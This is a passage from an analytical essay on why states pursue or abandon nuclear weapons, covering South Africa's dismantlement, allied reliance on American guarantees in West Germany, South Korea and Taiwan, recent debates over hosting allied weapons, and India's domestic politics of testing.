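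South Africa did all this without admitting that the bombs had existed. Under the plan de Klerk had accepted in November 1989, it would acknowledge making weapons-grade uranium but deny building bombs with it. Inspectors received a declaration listing hundreds of kilograms of the material and did not ask what it had been for. "They never asked us, so we never had to lie," recalled Waldo Stumpf, a senior official in the nuclear programme.

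On 24 March 1993, de Klerk disclosed to parliament that South Africa had completed six of seven planned nuclear devices (*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session*, 1993). He attributed the programme to Soviet expansion in southern Africa, the Cuban build-up in Angola, and South Africa's inability to count on outside help. By 1989, he said, there was a ceasefire in Angola, the Cubans were leaving, the Cold War was over, and South Africa had a chance of better relations with its neighbours and the wider world. He considered the deterrent superfluous by then, and also "an obstacle to the development of South Africa's international relations".

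### Was it the threat?

De Klerk's account closely matches the security model, and the timing supports it. South Africa had kept its bombs through years of sanctions but gave them up within fourteen months of the Angolan settlement. Van Wyk and Möser, drawing on archives and interviews, think the settlement drastically weakened the case for the weapons. According to MacKinnon's review (2025), Möser argues in a later book, *Disarming Apartheid*, that the fading Soviet and Cuban threat made it possible for de Klerk to disarm.

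Sagan doubts that a change in outside threats explains South Africa's decision, because de Klerk asked for the report on dismantlement in September 1989, two months before the Berlin Wall fell. This timing somewhat weakens the claim that the end of the Cold War caused the decision, but it does little to rule out the regional settlement as a cause, since that had been reached nine months before his request.

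The behaviour of Botha's government is harder to explain with the security model. It funded new facilities for missile warheads in 1988 and 1989, and South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989, while Cuban troops were withdrawing. The policy changed only after a new president replaced Botha, although a defender of the model could call this ordinary bureaucratic delay.

Some officials had turned against the bomb before the settlement. In a foreign ministry memorandum of September 1988, which van Wyk and Möser found in the archives, officials asked "against whom and how effectively can such a weapon be used" in Africa's open, sparsely populated terrain. The bomb had not stopped attacks by the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement fighting apartheid, and it had increased the country's isolation. Revealing it might even provoke the superpowers into striking first. All of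 these arguments would have applied equally well in 1980.

In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), Liberman drew on dozens of interviews with people involved in nuclear policy and concluded that the security model predicts South Africa's weapons programme only weakly, because the threat was remote and a nuclear deterrent was of limited use against it. The early dates don't fit the model well either. Scientists tested a scale model of a device, without nuclear material, in May 1974. The Cuban intervention came more than a year later, so it cannot have prompted the research, though it may well have influenced the decisions of 1978 and 1979.

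It is also unclear whose security the bombs protected. The day after de Klerk's speech, the ANC called his talk of Soviet expansion disingenuous and said the weapons' only purpose was to deter democracy, as Carlin reported in *ANC welcomes 'confession'* (1993). This is doubtful as an account of nuclear strategy, since the plan depended on a foreign military threat. But Pretoria regarded every radical black nationalist movement as a tool of Moscow or Beijing, and barely distinguished defending the country from defending white rule, which was in more danger in 1990 than in 1979.

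### Fear of the next government

By 1989 South Africa's leaders could see that majority rule was likely, and many scholars think they destroyed the bombs to keep them from the ANC. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* treats the end of apartheid as the most immediate cause. In *White Elephants*, Babbage argues that the government disarmed and joined the NPT to "tie the hands" of its successor.

Some South African officials feared that the ANC might gain control of the country's nuclear weapons. According to a foreign ministry note of November 1989, the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted to join the NPT as soon as possible because the ANC might take power. Niel Barnard, the head of intelligence, later said he had worried about the weapons reaching the ANC, partly because Nelson Mandela and the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi were close. He called this an important reason for dismantling them.

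It is less clear that the fear influenced de Klerk. He never mentioned it. Stumpf denied that it was a factor and said that the president did not want to complicate an already difficult transfer of power. Möser, according to MacKinnon, found no support for this explanation in the archives or his interviews. That conclusion seems too strong for the government as a whole, given the evidence that Möser and van Wyk had themselves published about the Atomic Energy Corporation and Barnard. De Klerk's silence also proves little, because in 1993 he was negotiating a new constitution with the ANC and had good reason not to insult it.

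Sagan's main evidence is that the government burned the programme's records and dismantled the weapons before inspectors could watch. He takes this as a strong sign that the government feared ANC control. But the plan to hide the arsenal from the inspectors, which came to light later, explains the same facts at least as well. And if the aim was to leave the ANC without the means to build a bomb, the government only partly achieved this, because it kept the highly enriched uranium, the hardest part to obtain. South Africa still has a large stock of it. De Klerk's successors also inherited a treaty obligation and regular inspections, which would make it hard to turn the uranium back into weapons unnoticed.

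### The wish to end isolation

De Klerk's words fit a third explanation better. Stumpf remembered him telling a small meeting in September 1989 that he would make South Africa an internationally respected country again. This meant releasing Mandela, moving to full democracy, dismantling the weapons and joining the NPT.

South Africa had strong economic reasons to negotiate a political settlement. Between 1975 and 1991 its economy grew by about 1.6 percent a year and its population by 3 percent. By one estimate, financial sanctions cost the country $15 billion to $27 billion. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, de Klerk said that the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but should negotiate before it was forced to yield.

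But isolation was painful in 1985 too, and ministers kept the bombs. The difference was that Botha would not end apartheid, and joining the NPT would have brought little relief while it lasted. When South African officials met the treaty's three sponsors (the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union) in December 1989, the sponsors still had little to offer unless apartheid ended. President George H. W. Bush lifted the main American sanctions on the day South Africa joined the treaty, but all five conditions for lifting them concerned apartheid. Möser's *Disarmament dividend* (2025) concludes that promises of sanctions relief are unlikely to stop a nuclear programme in a country under sanctions for several reasons.

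On the whole, the decision to end apartheid seems to explain the timing of the reversal better than the decline in outside threats does. It gave nuclear disarmament a benefit it had not had before, and it made keeping a secret arsenal dangerous for the people who had built it. The decline in threats mattered because it weakened opposition to disarmament. In 2017 de Klerk told Möser that the new situation had "robbed those who might have been against my decision" of their arguments. If Cuban troops had still been fighting near the Namibian border, the generals would have had a much better case for keeping the bombs.

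In the inequality, the value of the arsenal fell and the value of the alternative rose at about the same time. Any of several combinations of these changes would have been enough to change the decision, and we cannot tell from a single case which one did. Liberman found partial support for each of the theories he considered and warned that their predictions for South Africa overlap.

### Reasoning backwards

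South Africa illustrates a general objection that Sagan makes to the security model. Analysts see that a government has decided to build the bomb or give it up, then search the preceding years for the growing or fading threat they assume explains the decision. Most states have some enemy, and relations with enemies are always getting better or worse, so the search nearly always succeeds. The model can explain India's first nuclear test, ten years after China's, as a response to China only if it allows for very long delays.

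The other main source of evidence is what leaders say, and they have an interest in claiming that they acted for the nation's safety. The day after de Klerk's 1993 speech, for example, the CIA's intelligence brief *South Africa* (1993) described it as a bid to end international and domestic scrutiny. His emphasis shifted over time. In 1993 he spoke of threats and foreign relations. In a 2006 interview, which Arms Control Wonk's *de Klerk and Nuclear Weapons* quotes, he said that he had never been enthusiastic about the programme, and elsewhere he has said that it was "unspeakable" to think of destroying a neighbouring country's city. He may have believed all of this in 1993, but the speech alone cannot establish which reason mattered most.

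Sagan proposes examining how governments reached their decisions internally and testing the security model against rival explanations. Debs and Monteiro reply that such evidence does not refute a security explanation, because threats influence what leaders, officials and parties want. This is surely true to some extent, but if we treat every domestic motive as an indirect response to the outside world, no evidence about motives could count against the model.

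A better way to defend the threat explanation is to say in advance which states can get the bomb, and then check the whole record. Researchers who have done this find that no state has acquired nuclear weapons without perceiving a grave threat, and that no weak state has done so without a powerful ally. An analyst can compare armies and look up alliances without knowing whether a state went on to get the bomb, so this is a real improvement on searching for a threat after the fact.

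Some of the judgements are still open to interpretation, however. Analysts have to infer the threats a state "perceives" largely from what its leaders said. How to classify a state's alliances is also debatable. Debs and Monteiro group South Africa with states that had loose allies, although in 1977 President Carter's national security adviser told the South African ambassador that the United States would never intervene to defend a white minority government. One could instead classify South Africa as a state without allies that was stronger than its neighbours. Under their theory, either kind of state can get the bomb, so South Africa's success does little to test it.

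Predictions are harder to adjust than explanations of past decisions. In the early 1990s, realists such as Waltz expected nuclear weapons to spread as American guarantees lost credibility. At most two states, Pakistan and North Korea, have acquired them since 1989, and Pakistan probably had a weapon before then. Debs and Monteiro's version predicts that proliferation will stay slow as long as the United States remains militarily dominant, so a run of new nuclear states under those conditions would count against it.

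For reversals in particular, the evidence only modestly supports the simple security model. Argentina started to curb its nuclear programme soon after losing the Falklands War of 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power, which is the opposite of what the model predicts. South Korea and Taiwan stopped while their main enemies were still dangerous, under pressure from the ally they depended on.

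## When do allies under another state's nuclear protection think again?

South Korea and Taiwan dropped their nuclear weapons programmes under pressure from the United States, but they had also started them while under its protection. Of the thirty or so states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half were aligned with the United States, including five of its NATO allies, according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018). American protection evidently did not always keep allies from considering nuclear weapons.

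### How a promise can replace a bomb

Extended deterrence works if a possible attacker expects that attacking the ally will also mean war with its protector. The ally then gets much of the safety that its own arsenal would provide, without the expense or the dangerous years before the arsenal is ready.

The American promise to defend Europe with nuclear weapons was easiest to believe when the United States could strike the Soviet Union without suffering much in return. That changed in the late 1950s, when the Soviet Union developed missiles that could reach North America. An American president who used nuclear weapons to save Hamburg might now lose New York. Europeans wondered whether any president would take that risk, since no world government could force one to keep the promise.

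An ally that is unsure its protector would rescue it fears abandonment. The United States could not solve this simply by promising more, because an ally that is sure of rescue may provoke its enemy and drag its protector into a war, a danger that scholars call entrapment. Alliance treaties are often vague about what the protector would do.

Lanoszka argues that allies judge a protector's commitment more by the troops it stations on their territory than by its promises or even its nuclear weapons. Those troops would be in the fighting from the first day, and their deaths would make it hard for the protector to stay out. Before the First World War, the French general Ferdinand Foch said that France needed only a single British private, and that the French would make sure he was killed. Larger forces can also hold off an invasion until help comes, so the protector need not threaten nuclear war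 over the first town to fall. Joint planning lets the protector monitor the ally's army, which reduces the risk of being drawn into a war it doesn't want. If this is right, we would expect allies to reconsider forgoing nuclear weapons when their protector withdraws troops suddenly and without consulting them.

### Do guarantees reduce proliferation?

Singh and Way had already found that states without a great-power guarantee were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Bleek and Lorber (2014) examined the question directly in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combining a statistical analysis of many cases with a study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons.

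Other statistical work gives less support to the view that alliances prevent proliferation. Lanoszka cites one analysis in which nuclear protectors discouraged their allies from going further with a nuclear weapons programme but made little difference to whether they had one. In another, which tested how well earlier results held up, alliances correlated only weakly with proliferation.

The raw numbers look worse still. Twelve of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War, a count that Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, takes from the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy. But the United States mostly protected countries with dangerous neighbours, which had more reason than others to want a bomb in the first place. Suppose, with invented figures, that a threatened country has a 3 percent chance each year of taking up the nuclear option, that a guarantee halves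 this, and that a country without serious enemies has a chance of 0.5 percent. Over 40 years, the chances are:

- threatened, without a guarantee: 1 − 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 70 percent
- threatened, with a guarantee: 1 − 0.985⁴⁰ ≈ 45 percent
- no serious enemies, no guarantee: 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18 percent

About 12 of the 27 protected countries would take up the option, which matches the real count. They would do so far more often than safe countries without a protector, even though the guarantee had held back about seven protected countries. A study's answer therefore depends heavily on how well it measures threats, which may be one reason the studies disagree.

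### Threatening to leave

Gerzhoy (2015) argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a guarantee may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking nuclear weapons. An insecure ally can never be certain of its protector's future intentions, so it wants both the guarantee and a bomb. To stop it, the protector must threaten to abandon the ally if it continues its programme, and promise to stay if it gives the programme up. The threat works if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces.

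Lanoszka objects that this is paradoxical. If fear of abandonment makes allies start nuclear programmes, how can a threat of abandonment make them stop?

A simple model suggests an answer. Let safety from attack be worth 100 to the ally, and let q be its estimate of the chance that the protector would really fight for it. A weapons programme costs 20 and has an even chance of producing a working deterrent. The ally is safe if either the protector or the bomb works. Its options are then worth:

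- relying on the protector: 100q
- building a bomb and keeping the alliance: 100 × [1 − 0.5 × (1 − q)] − 20
- building a bomb and losing the alliance: 100 × 0.5 − 20 = 30

| Trust in the protector (q) | Rely on protector | Build, keep alliance | Build, lose alliance | What the ally does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 | 70 | 30 | Never starts |
| 0.5 | 50 | 55 | 30 | Starts, but stops if threatened |
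| 0.2 | 20 | 40 | 30 | Starts, and continues even if threatened |

With these figures, the ally starts a programme once its trust in its protector falls below 0.6, but the protector can stop it by threatening to leave as long as that trust stays above 0.3. Doubt and threats have opposite effects because ordinary doubt makes the alliance less valuable whatever the ally does, while a conditional threat takes the alliance away only if the ally builds.

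Lanoszka's worry is still reasonable, because threatening to leave can itself reduce trust. A protector that threatens to leave over this dispute might leave over the next one, and if trust drops below 0.3, the threat backfires. Gerzhoy's theory therefore requires the protector to promise to stay as well as threaten to leave. Miller, who mostly admires the theory, finds it unclear how many troops or what kind of consultation would make that promise convincing. He also asks why allies don't foresee the pressure and refrain from starting a nuclear weapons program. He suggests that before the 1970s the United States had no reputation for enforcing restraint.

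### West Germany

West Germany bordered the Soviet bloc and could not have stopped a Soviet invasion alone. In 1954 its chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, promised that it would not produce nuclear weapons on its territory, as part of the settlement that ended the Western occupation and brought the country into NATO. Around the same time, President Dwight Eisenhower began to rely more on nuclear weapons and less on expensive armies. West Germans had reason to dislike both changes. A 1955 NATO exercise simulating a nuclear war on the alliance's territory produced an estimate of more than five million West German casualties.

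In July 1956 the *New York Times* reported that America's top military officer wanted to cut the army by a third. Adenauer wrote to the American secretary of state that Europe was "losing confidence in the reliability of the United States". That autumn he predicted in a letter that American troops would be gone from Germany within four years. In October he appointed Franz Josef Strauss, his minister for atomic affairs, as defence minister, and by the end of 1957 West Germany had joined France and Italy in a secret project to develop nuclear weapons. Charles de Gaulle cancelled it in June 1958, soon after returning to power.

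The reported troop cuts explain the project's timing better than a growing Soviet threat does, because relations with the Soviet Union had been improving before the project began. The report was enough to alarm Adenauer, even though Eisenhower's government denied it and never made the cuts.

West Germany had no weapons programme after that, but it kept the option open. Adenauer told President Kennedy that his 1954 promise was binding only as long as "circumstances remain unchanged". His successors resisted a nonproliferation treaty while the country's nuclear industry grew. In 1963, American intelligence found no sign of weapons plans. According to a 1966 estimate, since published by the National Security Archive, the country could produce enough fissile material for a weapon within two years.

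The United States first tried to offer a substitute, a Multilateral Force of nuclear-armed ships that NATO members would jointly crew and control. President Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that one purpose was to make it harder for the Germans to press for their own weapons, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* show. The Soviet Union objected that the plan would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease", Britain and France disliked it, and President Lyndon Johnson gave it up. West Germany instead got a seat in a NATO group that discussed nuclear planning but made no decisions.

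American leaders also considered threats. In September 1962 Kennedy told the British defence minister that the United States might have to "haul out" of Europe if Germany began a weapons programme. This shows what Kennedy was thinking rather than what the Germans heard. Gerzhoy's case rests largely on a conversation in February 1968. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told a senior West German politician, Rainer Barzel, that a German bomb would "tear apart the Alliance".

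Lanoszka doubts that this warning was decisive. The government in Bonn had already decided against its own arsenal, and Barzel seems to have left the threat out of his report to the chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger. In any case, Kiesinger never signed the NPT. His coalition was split over it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. His successor, Willy Brandt, signed on 28 November 1969, weeks after taking office, because he wanted better relations with Eastern Europe and because the Soviet bloc had made the treaty a test of his sincerity. Germany had also won concessions on inspections and on how long the treaty would last. Parliament ratified it in 1975.

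Some German reluctance had little to do with security. American officials wrote in *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967) that the Germans did not want to renounce nuclear weapons forever without some progress towards reunification, which the Soviet Union opposed.

The United States also had little economic leverage. West Germany had agreed to buy American weapons to offset the cost of American troops, but under the 1964 agreement it paid only $267 million of $1.14 billion in the first year. Still, its leaders knew how much they depended on American protection. Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr warned in 1968 that refusing the treaty would isolate the country and strain relations with the United States. "There is of course nothing you can do against a superpower," Kiesinger said. It seems that dependence on the United States ruled out a German bomb and that German politics determined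 when the government said so formally.

### South Korea

South Korea provides better evidence on how American troops affect these decisions, because the threat from North Korea was severe both before and after the South Korean government changed its mind about nuclear weapons. In January 1968 North Korean commandos attacked the residence of President Park Chung-hee. Park asked for an automatic American response to any further raid, and President Johnson's envoy refused. Park still did not start a nuclear weapons programme.

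In August 1969 President Richard Nixon told South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, that the United States would not reduce its commitments in the Pacific. Within months Nixon decided to withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea, which cut the force from about 61,000 to 40,000. Park had sent troops to fight alongside the Americans in Vietnam, partly because he believed this would keep American soldiers in Korea, and he called the news a "profound shock". In August 1970 Vice President Spiro Agnew said all the American troops would leave within five years. That month Park's government founded two agencies to look into developing weapons, including nuclear ones, and work on a bomb began in 1972.

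The United States left its nuclear weapons in South Korea, where it had kept hundreds since the 1960s. If those weapons had been what reassured Park, he should have felt as secure as before.

South Korea needed foreign help to produce plutonium. By 1974 it had contracts with a French company to design a reprocessing plant and with a Belgian company for fuel facilities, and it was buying a reactor from Canada. American officials discovered the programme late that year, a few months after India's nuclear explosion had made them more alert to such purchases.

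President Gerald Ford's government threatened to block financing for a nuclear power station and pressed the foreign suppliers to withdraw. The threat was serious because South Korea's dependence on imported energy had risen from under 10 percent to over 50 percent, and its plans to reduce that dependence relied on American reactors and fuel. At the same time, Ford shelved further troop cuts and offered better weapons. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975, and France later withdrew from the reprocessing deal.

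There is little evidence that the United States also threatened to end the alliance, though scholars often say it did, and some of that evidence comes from interviews conducted decades later. In 1976 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld reportedly warned of a review of the entire relationship, which could have meant something short of ending the alliance. A British ambassador recorded at the time that his American colleague had described a narrower threat, to cut off economic aid and withdraw the nuclear weapons. Lanoszka found no document with an unambiguous threat to abandon South Korea, and he thinks that economic and technological dependence was the main reason Park backed down. The programme was also at an early stage, so Park had little to give up.

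Jimmy Carter nearly undid this success. He campaigned on withdrawing all American troops from South Korea and ordered the withdrawal in May 1977. In the month Carter was elected, Park had told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully but quietly. During the dispute over the withdrawal, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested to the American ambassador that the United States could give South Korea the same "nuclear umbrella" it gave Japan. South Korea had been under that umbrella for years, and the ambassador was appalled at the scientist's ignorance. But the remark also shows that a formal guarantee can mean little to people who expect the troops to leave.

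Carter eventually dropped the plan. South Korea continued to violate safeguards into the early 1980s, though it is uncertain whether the violations still served a weapons programme.

### Taiwan

Taiwan's government started a weapons programme in 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States at the time, but the protection it promised soon became doubtful as Nixon sought better relations with China and reduced American forces on the island.

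American officials pressed Taiwan hard in the 1970s to stop its nuclear weapons work, partly because a Taiwanese bomb could have spoiled American relations with China. They did so quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. In 1976 and 1977 they obtained a promise not to reprocess spent fuel and made Taiwan dismantle sensitive equipment. Lanoszka writes that Taiwan evaded many of these efforts and dates a second period of weapons work to 1987 and 1988. It ended after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States in January 1988. The Americans then had Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

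Taiwan does not fit easily with the idea that a protector must combine threats with a promise to stay. The United States ended its diplomatic recognition of Taiwan in 1979 and the defence treaty a year later, yet it still got Taiwan to give up its nuclear weapons programme. Taiwan bought its arms and reactor fuel mainly from the United States and had nobody else to turn to. The threat of losing the remaining American support was apparently enough, but only with the help of an informant inside the programme. The case fits Lanoszka's conclusion that it is easier for a protector to prevent an ally's interest in nuclear weapons than to end it later.

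### South Korea since the Cold War

The United States removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and North Korea first tested one in 2006. Polls in recent years have regularly found that most South Koreans favour a national arsenal. In August 2026 President Donald Trump suddenly ordered cuts to joint military exercises. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,001 people taken afterwards, 65 percent said that South Korea should have its own nuclear weapons and 30 percent were opposed, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 9/1/26* (2026). The margin of error was about 3 points.

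South Korea's policy is still to forgo nuclear weapons. President Yoon Suk Yeol raised the possibility of building them in January 2023, but a few months later he agreed not to, in return for visits by nuclear-armed American submarines and other signs of commitment. Park got similar commitments from Ford in the 1970s, but Yoon got his without starting a weapons programme.

A large majority for nuclear weapons in the polls is weak evidence that a government is about to pursue them. People who tell a pollster they support a bomb do not have to choose between it and the alliance, or live with the sanctions that might follow. Park began his programme in secret, without asking the public. Public support matters more in a democracy, where it would make a decision to build easier to defend, but South Korean governments have had that support for years without deciding to build.

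### Hosting an ally's weapons

Several other allies are instead reconsidering whether to host an ally's nuclear weapons. A host does not control the weapons. The United States keeps custody of those it stations in Europe, and only its president can authorise their use. By the 1960s West Germany hosted so many that the American ambassador called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", although it owned none.

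Finland's repeal of its ban in June 2026 lets NATO allies bring nuclear weapons into the country for its defence. In July, Lithuania's parliamentary parties agreed on a plan to lift a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons and foreign bases, as reported in CNA's *Lithuania moves to end nuclear weapon ban as 'situation getting worse'* (2026). By October the plan had moved a step further, and the Kremlin's spokesman warned that it risked raising tensions, according to Euronews' *Lithuania takes further step towards lifting nuclear weapons ban* (2026). Neither country is seeking its own nuclear weapons.

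Since 1967, Japanese governments have held to three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to produce them, and not to allow them into the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government is considering an emergency exception to the third, according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026). It had made no final decision by early December 2026. The exception would allow American weapons into Japan during a crisis but keep the ban on Japanese ones. Japan has hedged before when it doubted the United States. After China's 1964 test, and as the American war in Vietnam went badly, it made uranium centrifuges a national priority, and it did not ratify the NPT until 1976.

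Poland's President Nawrocki has not ruled out a national nuclear weapons programme, but the government, which would have to run it, has not adopted the idea. The government doesn't want to host allied weapons either. The deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said in August that "Poland does not want to have nuclear warheads on its territory" (Jack, 2026, *Poland rules out hosting nuclear weapons*). Poland wants to take part in NATO's nuclear deterrence without hosting warheads. It has held early talks with the United States about this and has joined a French initiative to extend France's deterrent to European partners.

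The French offer would give Poland a second, nearer protector. But France built its own bomb partly because it doubted American protection, and Poles can likewise ask whether a French president would risk Paris to defend Warsaw. France also has far fewer nuclear weapons and troops to offer than the United States.

Hosting an ally's nuclear weapons may not make a country much safer. *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that an alliance with a nuclear-armed state did more to prevent armed conflict than weapons stationed locally, which made little difference. One reason may be that the protector has already paid for the weapons and can still decide not to use them. The weapons might still reassure the host, though they did not reassure South Korea's President Park in 1970.

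### Should allies build their own?

The main argument for a national arsenal is that it would remove doubt about whether the protector would come to its ally's defense. An enemy may question whether an American president would risk a nuclear attack on New York to defend Seoul, but it has less reason to doubt that South Korea would do its utmost to save itself. The arsenal would not depend on American elections, and the United States could shed some of the cost and danger of defending others. Kenneth Waltz went further, arguing in 1981 that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would reduce the risk of war because the weapons make leaders more careful.

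The arguments against an ally building its own bomb are more specific to each country. Seoul is close to the North Korean border, and South Korea is too small to absorb a nuclear strike, so its threat to use nuclear weapons first might not be very believable. Neighbours that feel threatened may arm in turn. Each new arsenal also lets another government turn a local war nuclear and creates a risk of accidents in another military, which was Sagan's main reply to Waltz. The ally would also have to get through the years before its bomb is ready, perhaps under sanctions and without the nuclear fuel it imports.

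For an ally that still has a fairly reliable protector, the case against pursuing nuclear weapons seems much stronger. It would risk protection it already has for a weapon it might not get. If the protector left for good, an arsenal would become more valuable but also more dangerous to build, since an enemy could attack before the arsenal was finished. An ally that expects to lose its protector therefore has a reason to start early, while the protector's troops are still there. Park's government set up its weapons agencies in 1970, before the American division had left.

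## How do domestic politics and leaders change the decision?

When the United States withdrew a division from South Korea, President Park secretly started work on nuclear weapons. Japan's leaders also doubted American protection in those years, but they only kept the nuclear option open. One reason is that Japan was in less danger. Another may be that the two countries' leaders depended on different kinds of people to stay in power. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, points out that the security fears of South Korea, Taiwan and Israel had stayed much the same for thirty years while some of their nuclear policies had changed, so those fears cannot explain the changes.

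### Three domestic explanations

Sagan's domestic politics model focuses on the scientists, officers and politicians who gain money, jobs or prestige from a weapons programme, whether or not it makes the country safer. Scientists typically propose the project and find a sponsor in the military. Together they win over the government by playing up foreign threats and playing down costs. A threat gives them an opportunity, but their success depends on their strength at home. A government reverses course when the programme's opponents become more powerful than its supporters, or when new leaders can blame the programme on their predecessors.

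Realists accept that such lobbying happens but think it settles only details, such as how many missiles to buy. Sagan concedes that nobody has a good theory of when these coalitions form and win. Without such a theory, researchers can easily find a powerful lobby after a country has built a bomb, just as they can easily find a threat.

Solingen looks instead at how a government's supporters make their living. Some governments depend on banks, exporters and skilled professionals who need foreign markets, loans and technology. Since the 1970s, the United States and other suppliers have restricted trade with countries that refuse nuclear inspections. A company that wants to import advanced computers therefore has a reason to care about inspections, even if it has no interest in nuclear weapons. Reformers also have a domestic reason to cut a large nuclear programme, because it supports the state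 companies and bureaucracies they want to shrink. Governments that rely on protected industries, state employees or nationalist and radical religious movements lose less from isolation and may gain from defying foreigners. Solingen limits the argument to states that considered nuclear weapons after the first five nuclear powers did, when the world economy was more integrated.

Jacques Hymans argues that the choice depends on how the leader sees the nation. He expects leaders to seek the bomb if they are "oppositional nationalists", who see their country as locked in conflict with a hostile outsider and as that outsider's equal or superior. The first belief produces fear and the second pride. A leader who felt only fear might look for a protector, while one who felt only pride might want advanced nuclear technology but not a weapon. Hymans tested this theory on France, Australia, Argentina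 and India.

### India after the Chinese test

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. India's prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, opposed building one in response, partly because of an estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for the capability, saying India could have a bomb in 18 months and fifty of them for less than $21 million. His figure left out the reactors, the plants to separate plutonium, and the value of other work his scientists would have to drop. Solingen cites a much higher estimate, that a weapons programme would take three-quarters of the money in India's proposed fourth five-year plan.

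Shastri rebuked legislators for quoting Bhabha's figures, but he compromised with the bomb's supporters in his own party and in the commission. He allowed a secret project that would let India set off a "peaceful nuclear explosion" within six months of a political decision. Such a device works like a bomb but has a stated civilian purpose, such as excavation. Shastri and Bhabha both died in January 1966. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and halted the project.

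Sagan argues that a government convinced it needed a deterrent would have started a crash programme or found a protector, and India did neither. In 1963 American intelligence thought India could test a device by 1967 or 1968, but India did not test one until 1974. Its officials rejected a guarantee from any single power as incompatible with non-alignment, India's policy of staying out of the Cold War blocs. They also refused to host foreign bases and publicly doubted that any guarantee would be credible.

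The scientists kept some freedom to act on their own. *When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) reports that in 1969 members of the commission decided to build a small reactor without asking the new prime minister, Indira Gandhi. After Sarabhai died in 1971, those who wanted a bomb lobbied Gandhi directly. They also allied with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive charges that squeeze a plutonium core evenly.

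### Why did Gandhi approve the test?

Indira Gandhi decided on India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974 with a few personal advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their plans. The defence minister heard about the test ten days before it took place, and the foreign minister 48 hours before. K. B. Lall, a former defence secretary, later said that neither the ministry nor security concerns had prompted the test.

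Gandhi faced a recession, riots in several regions, a split in her party and a railway strike. In June 1974 the Indian Institute of Public Opinion found that 91 percent of literate adults knew about the nuclear explosion and that 90 percent of those were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month, which the institute attributed partly to her crackdown on the strike.

Sagan thinks that domestic concerns probably mattered most in Gandhi's decision to approve the test, but he acknowledges that there is no firm evidence of her motives. She asked no questions at the decisive meetings in early 1974 and did not explain her approval. Even scientists who had pushed for the test say it is impossible to know why she agreed. In a later interview she denied that domestic concerns had influenced her, though she admitted that the test "would have been useful for elections".

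The polls show that India's 1974 nuclear test was popular, but they are weaker evidence that Indira Gandhi ordered it to gain popularity. She kept the generals out of the decision, which suggests that military needs came second, but a leader who feared foreign pressure might also have told as few people as possible. Datasets usually date the revived programme to 1972, when Gandhi was at the height of her popularity after India defeated Pakistan. Her troubles in 1973 and 1974 may therefore explain the timing of the test, but not why her scientists had a device nearly ready.

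India's 1974 nuclear test is also hard to explain by security alone. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier towards India during the 1971 war, which could have convinced Indira Gandhi that the country needed a deterrent. But India did not follow the test with a systematic programme of weapons or further tests, and it was unprepared when Canada immediately cut off nuclear assistance. Gandhi seems to have decided quickly, with little planning for what would follow. If she wanted popularity, it didn't last. In June 1975, facing mass protests and a court ruling against her election, she declared a state of emergency.

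### From 1974 to 1998

India did not test again for the next 24 years. Indira's son and successor, Rajiv Gandhi, presented a plan for worldwide disarmament at the United Nations in 1988. Around the same time, as evidence of Pakistan's progress accumulated, he let the scientists start building weapons. In 1995 Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao had his scientists prepare a test, but American satellites spotted the work and he called it off under pressure from Washington. By then, negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests were well advanced, and India's nuclear scientists feared they would soon lose the chance to test.

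The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had long wanted India to be openly nuclear-armed. Its predecessor party had called for a bomb soon after China's 1964 test. The BJP's leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, took office in May 1996 and wanted to test, but his government fell after 13 days. He returned to power in March 1998, and India exploded five devices that May. Pakistan tested its own devices later that month.

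Vajpayee told President Bill Clinton that India had tested nuclear weapons because of China and Pakistan. But neither threat was new, and Vajpayee had wanted to test two years earlier. Hymans treats him as an oppositional nationalist who did what his predecessors had been unwilling to do. The change of leader explains the timing of the tests very well. But India might not have held back indefinitely under another leader, since Rao had come close to testing and the same scientists kept asking for tests.

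Solingen's theory explains India less well. The country had been opening its economy since 1991, which should have made its leaders more cautious. Rao may well have worried about sanctions, but Vajpayee tested anyway and then continued the economic reforms.

### Argentina and Brazil

The armed forces took power in Brazil in 1964 and in Argentina in 1976. Both military governments refused to join the NPT and wanted to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel themselves. Brazil bought reactors and fuel technology from West Germany in 1975, and its armed forces also ran secret nuclear projects. The navy dominated Argentina's atomic energy commission.

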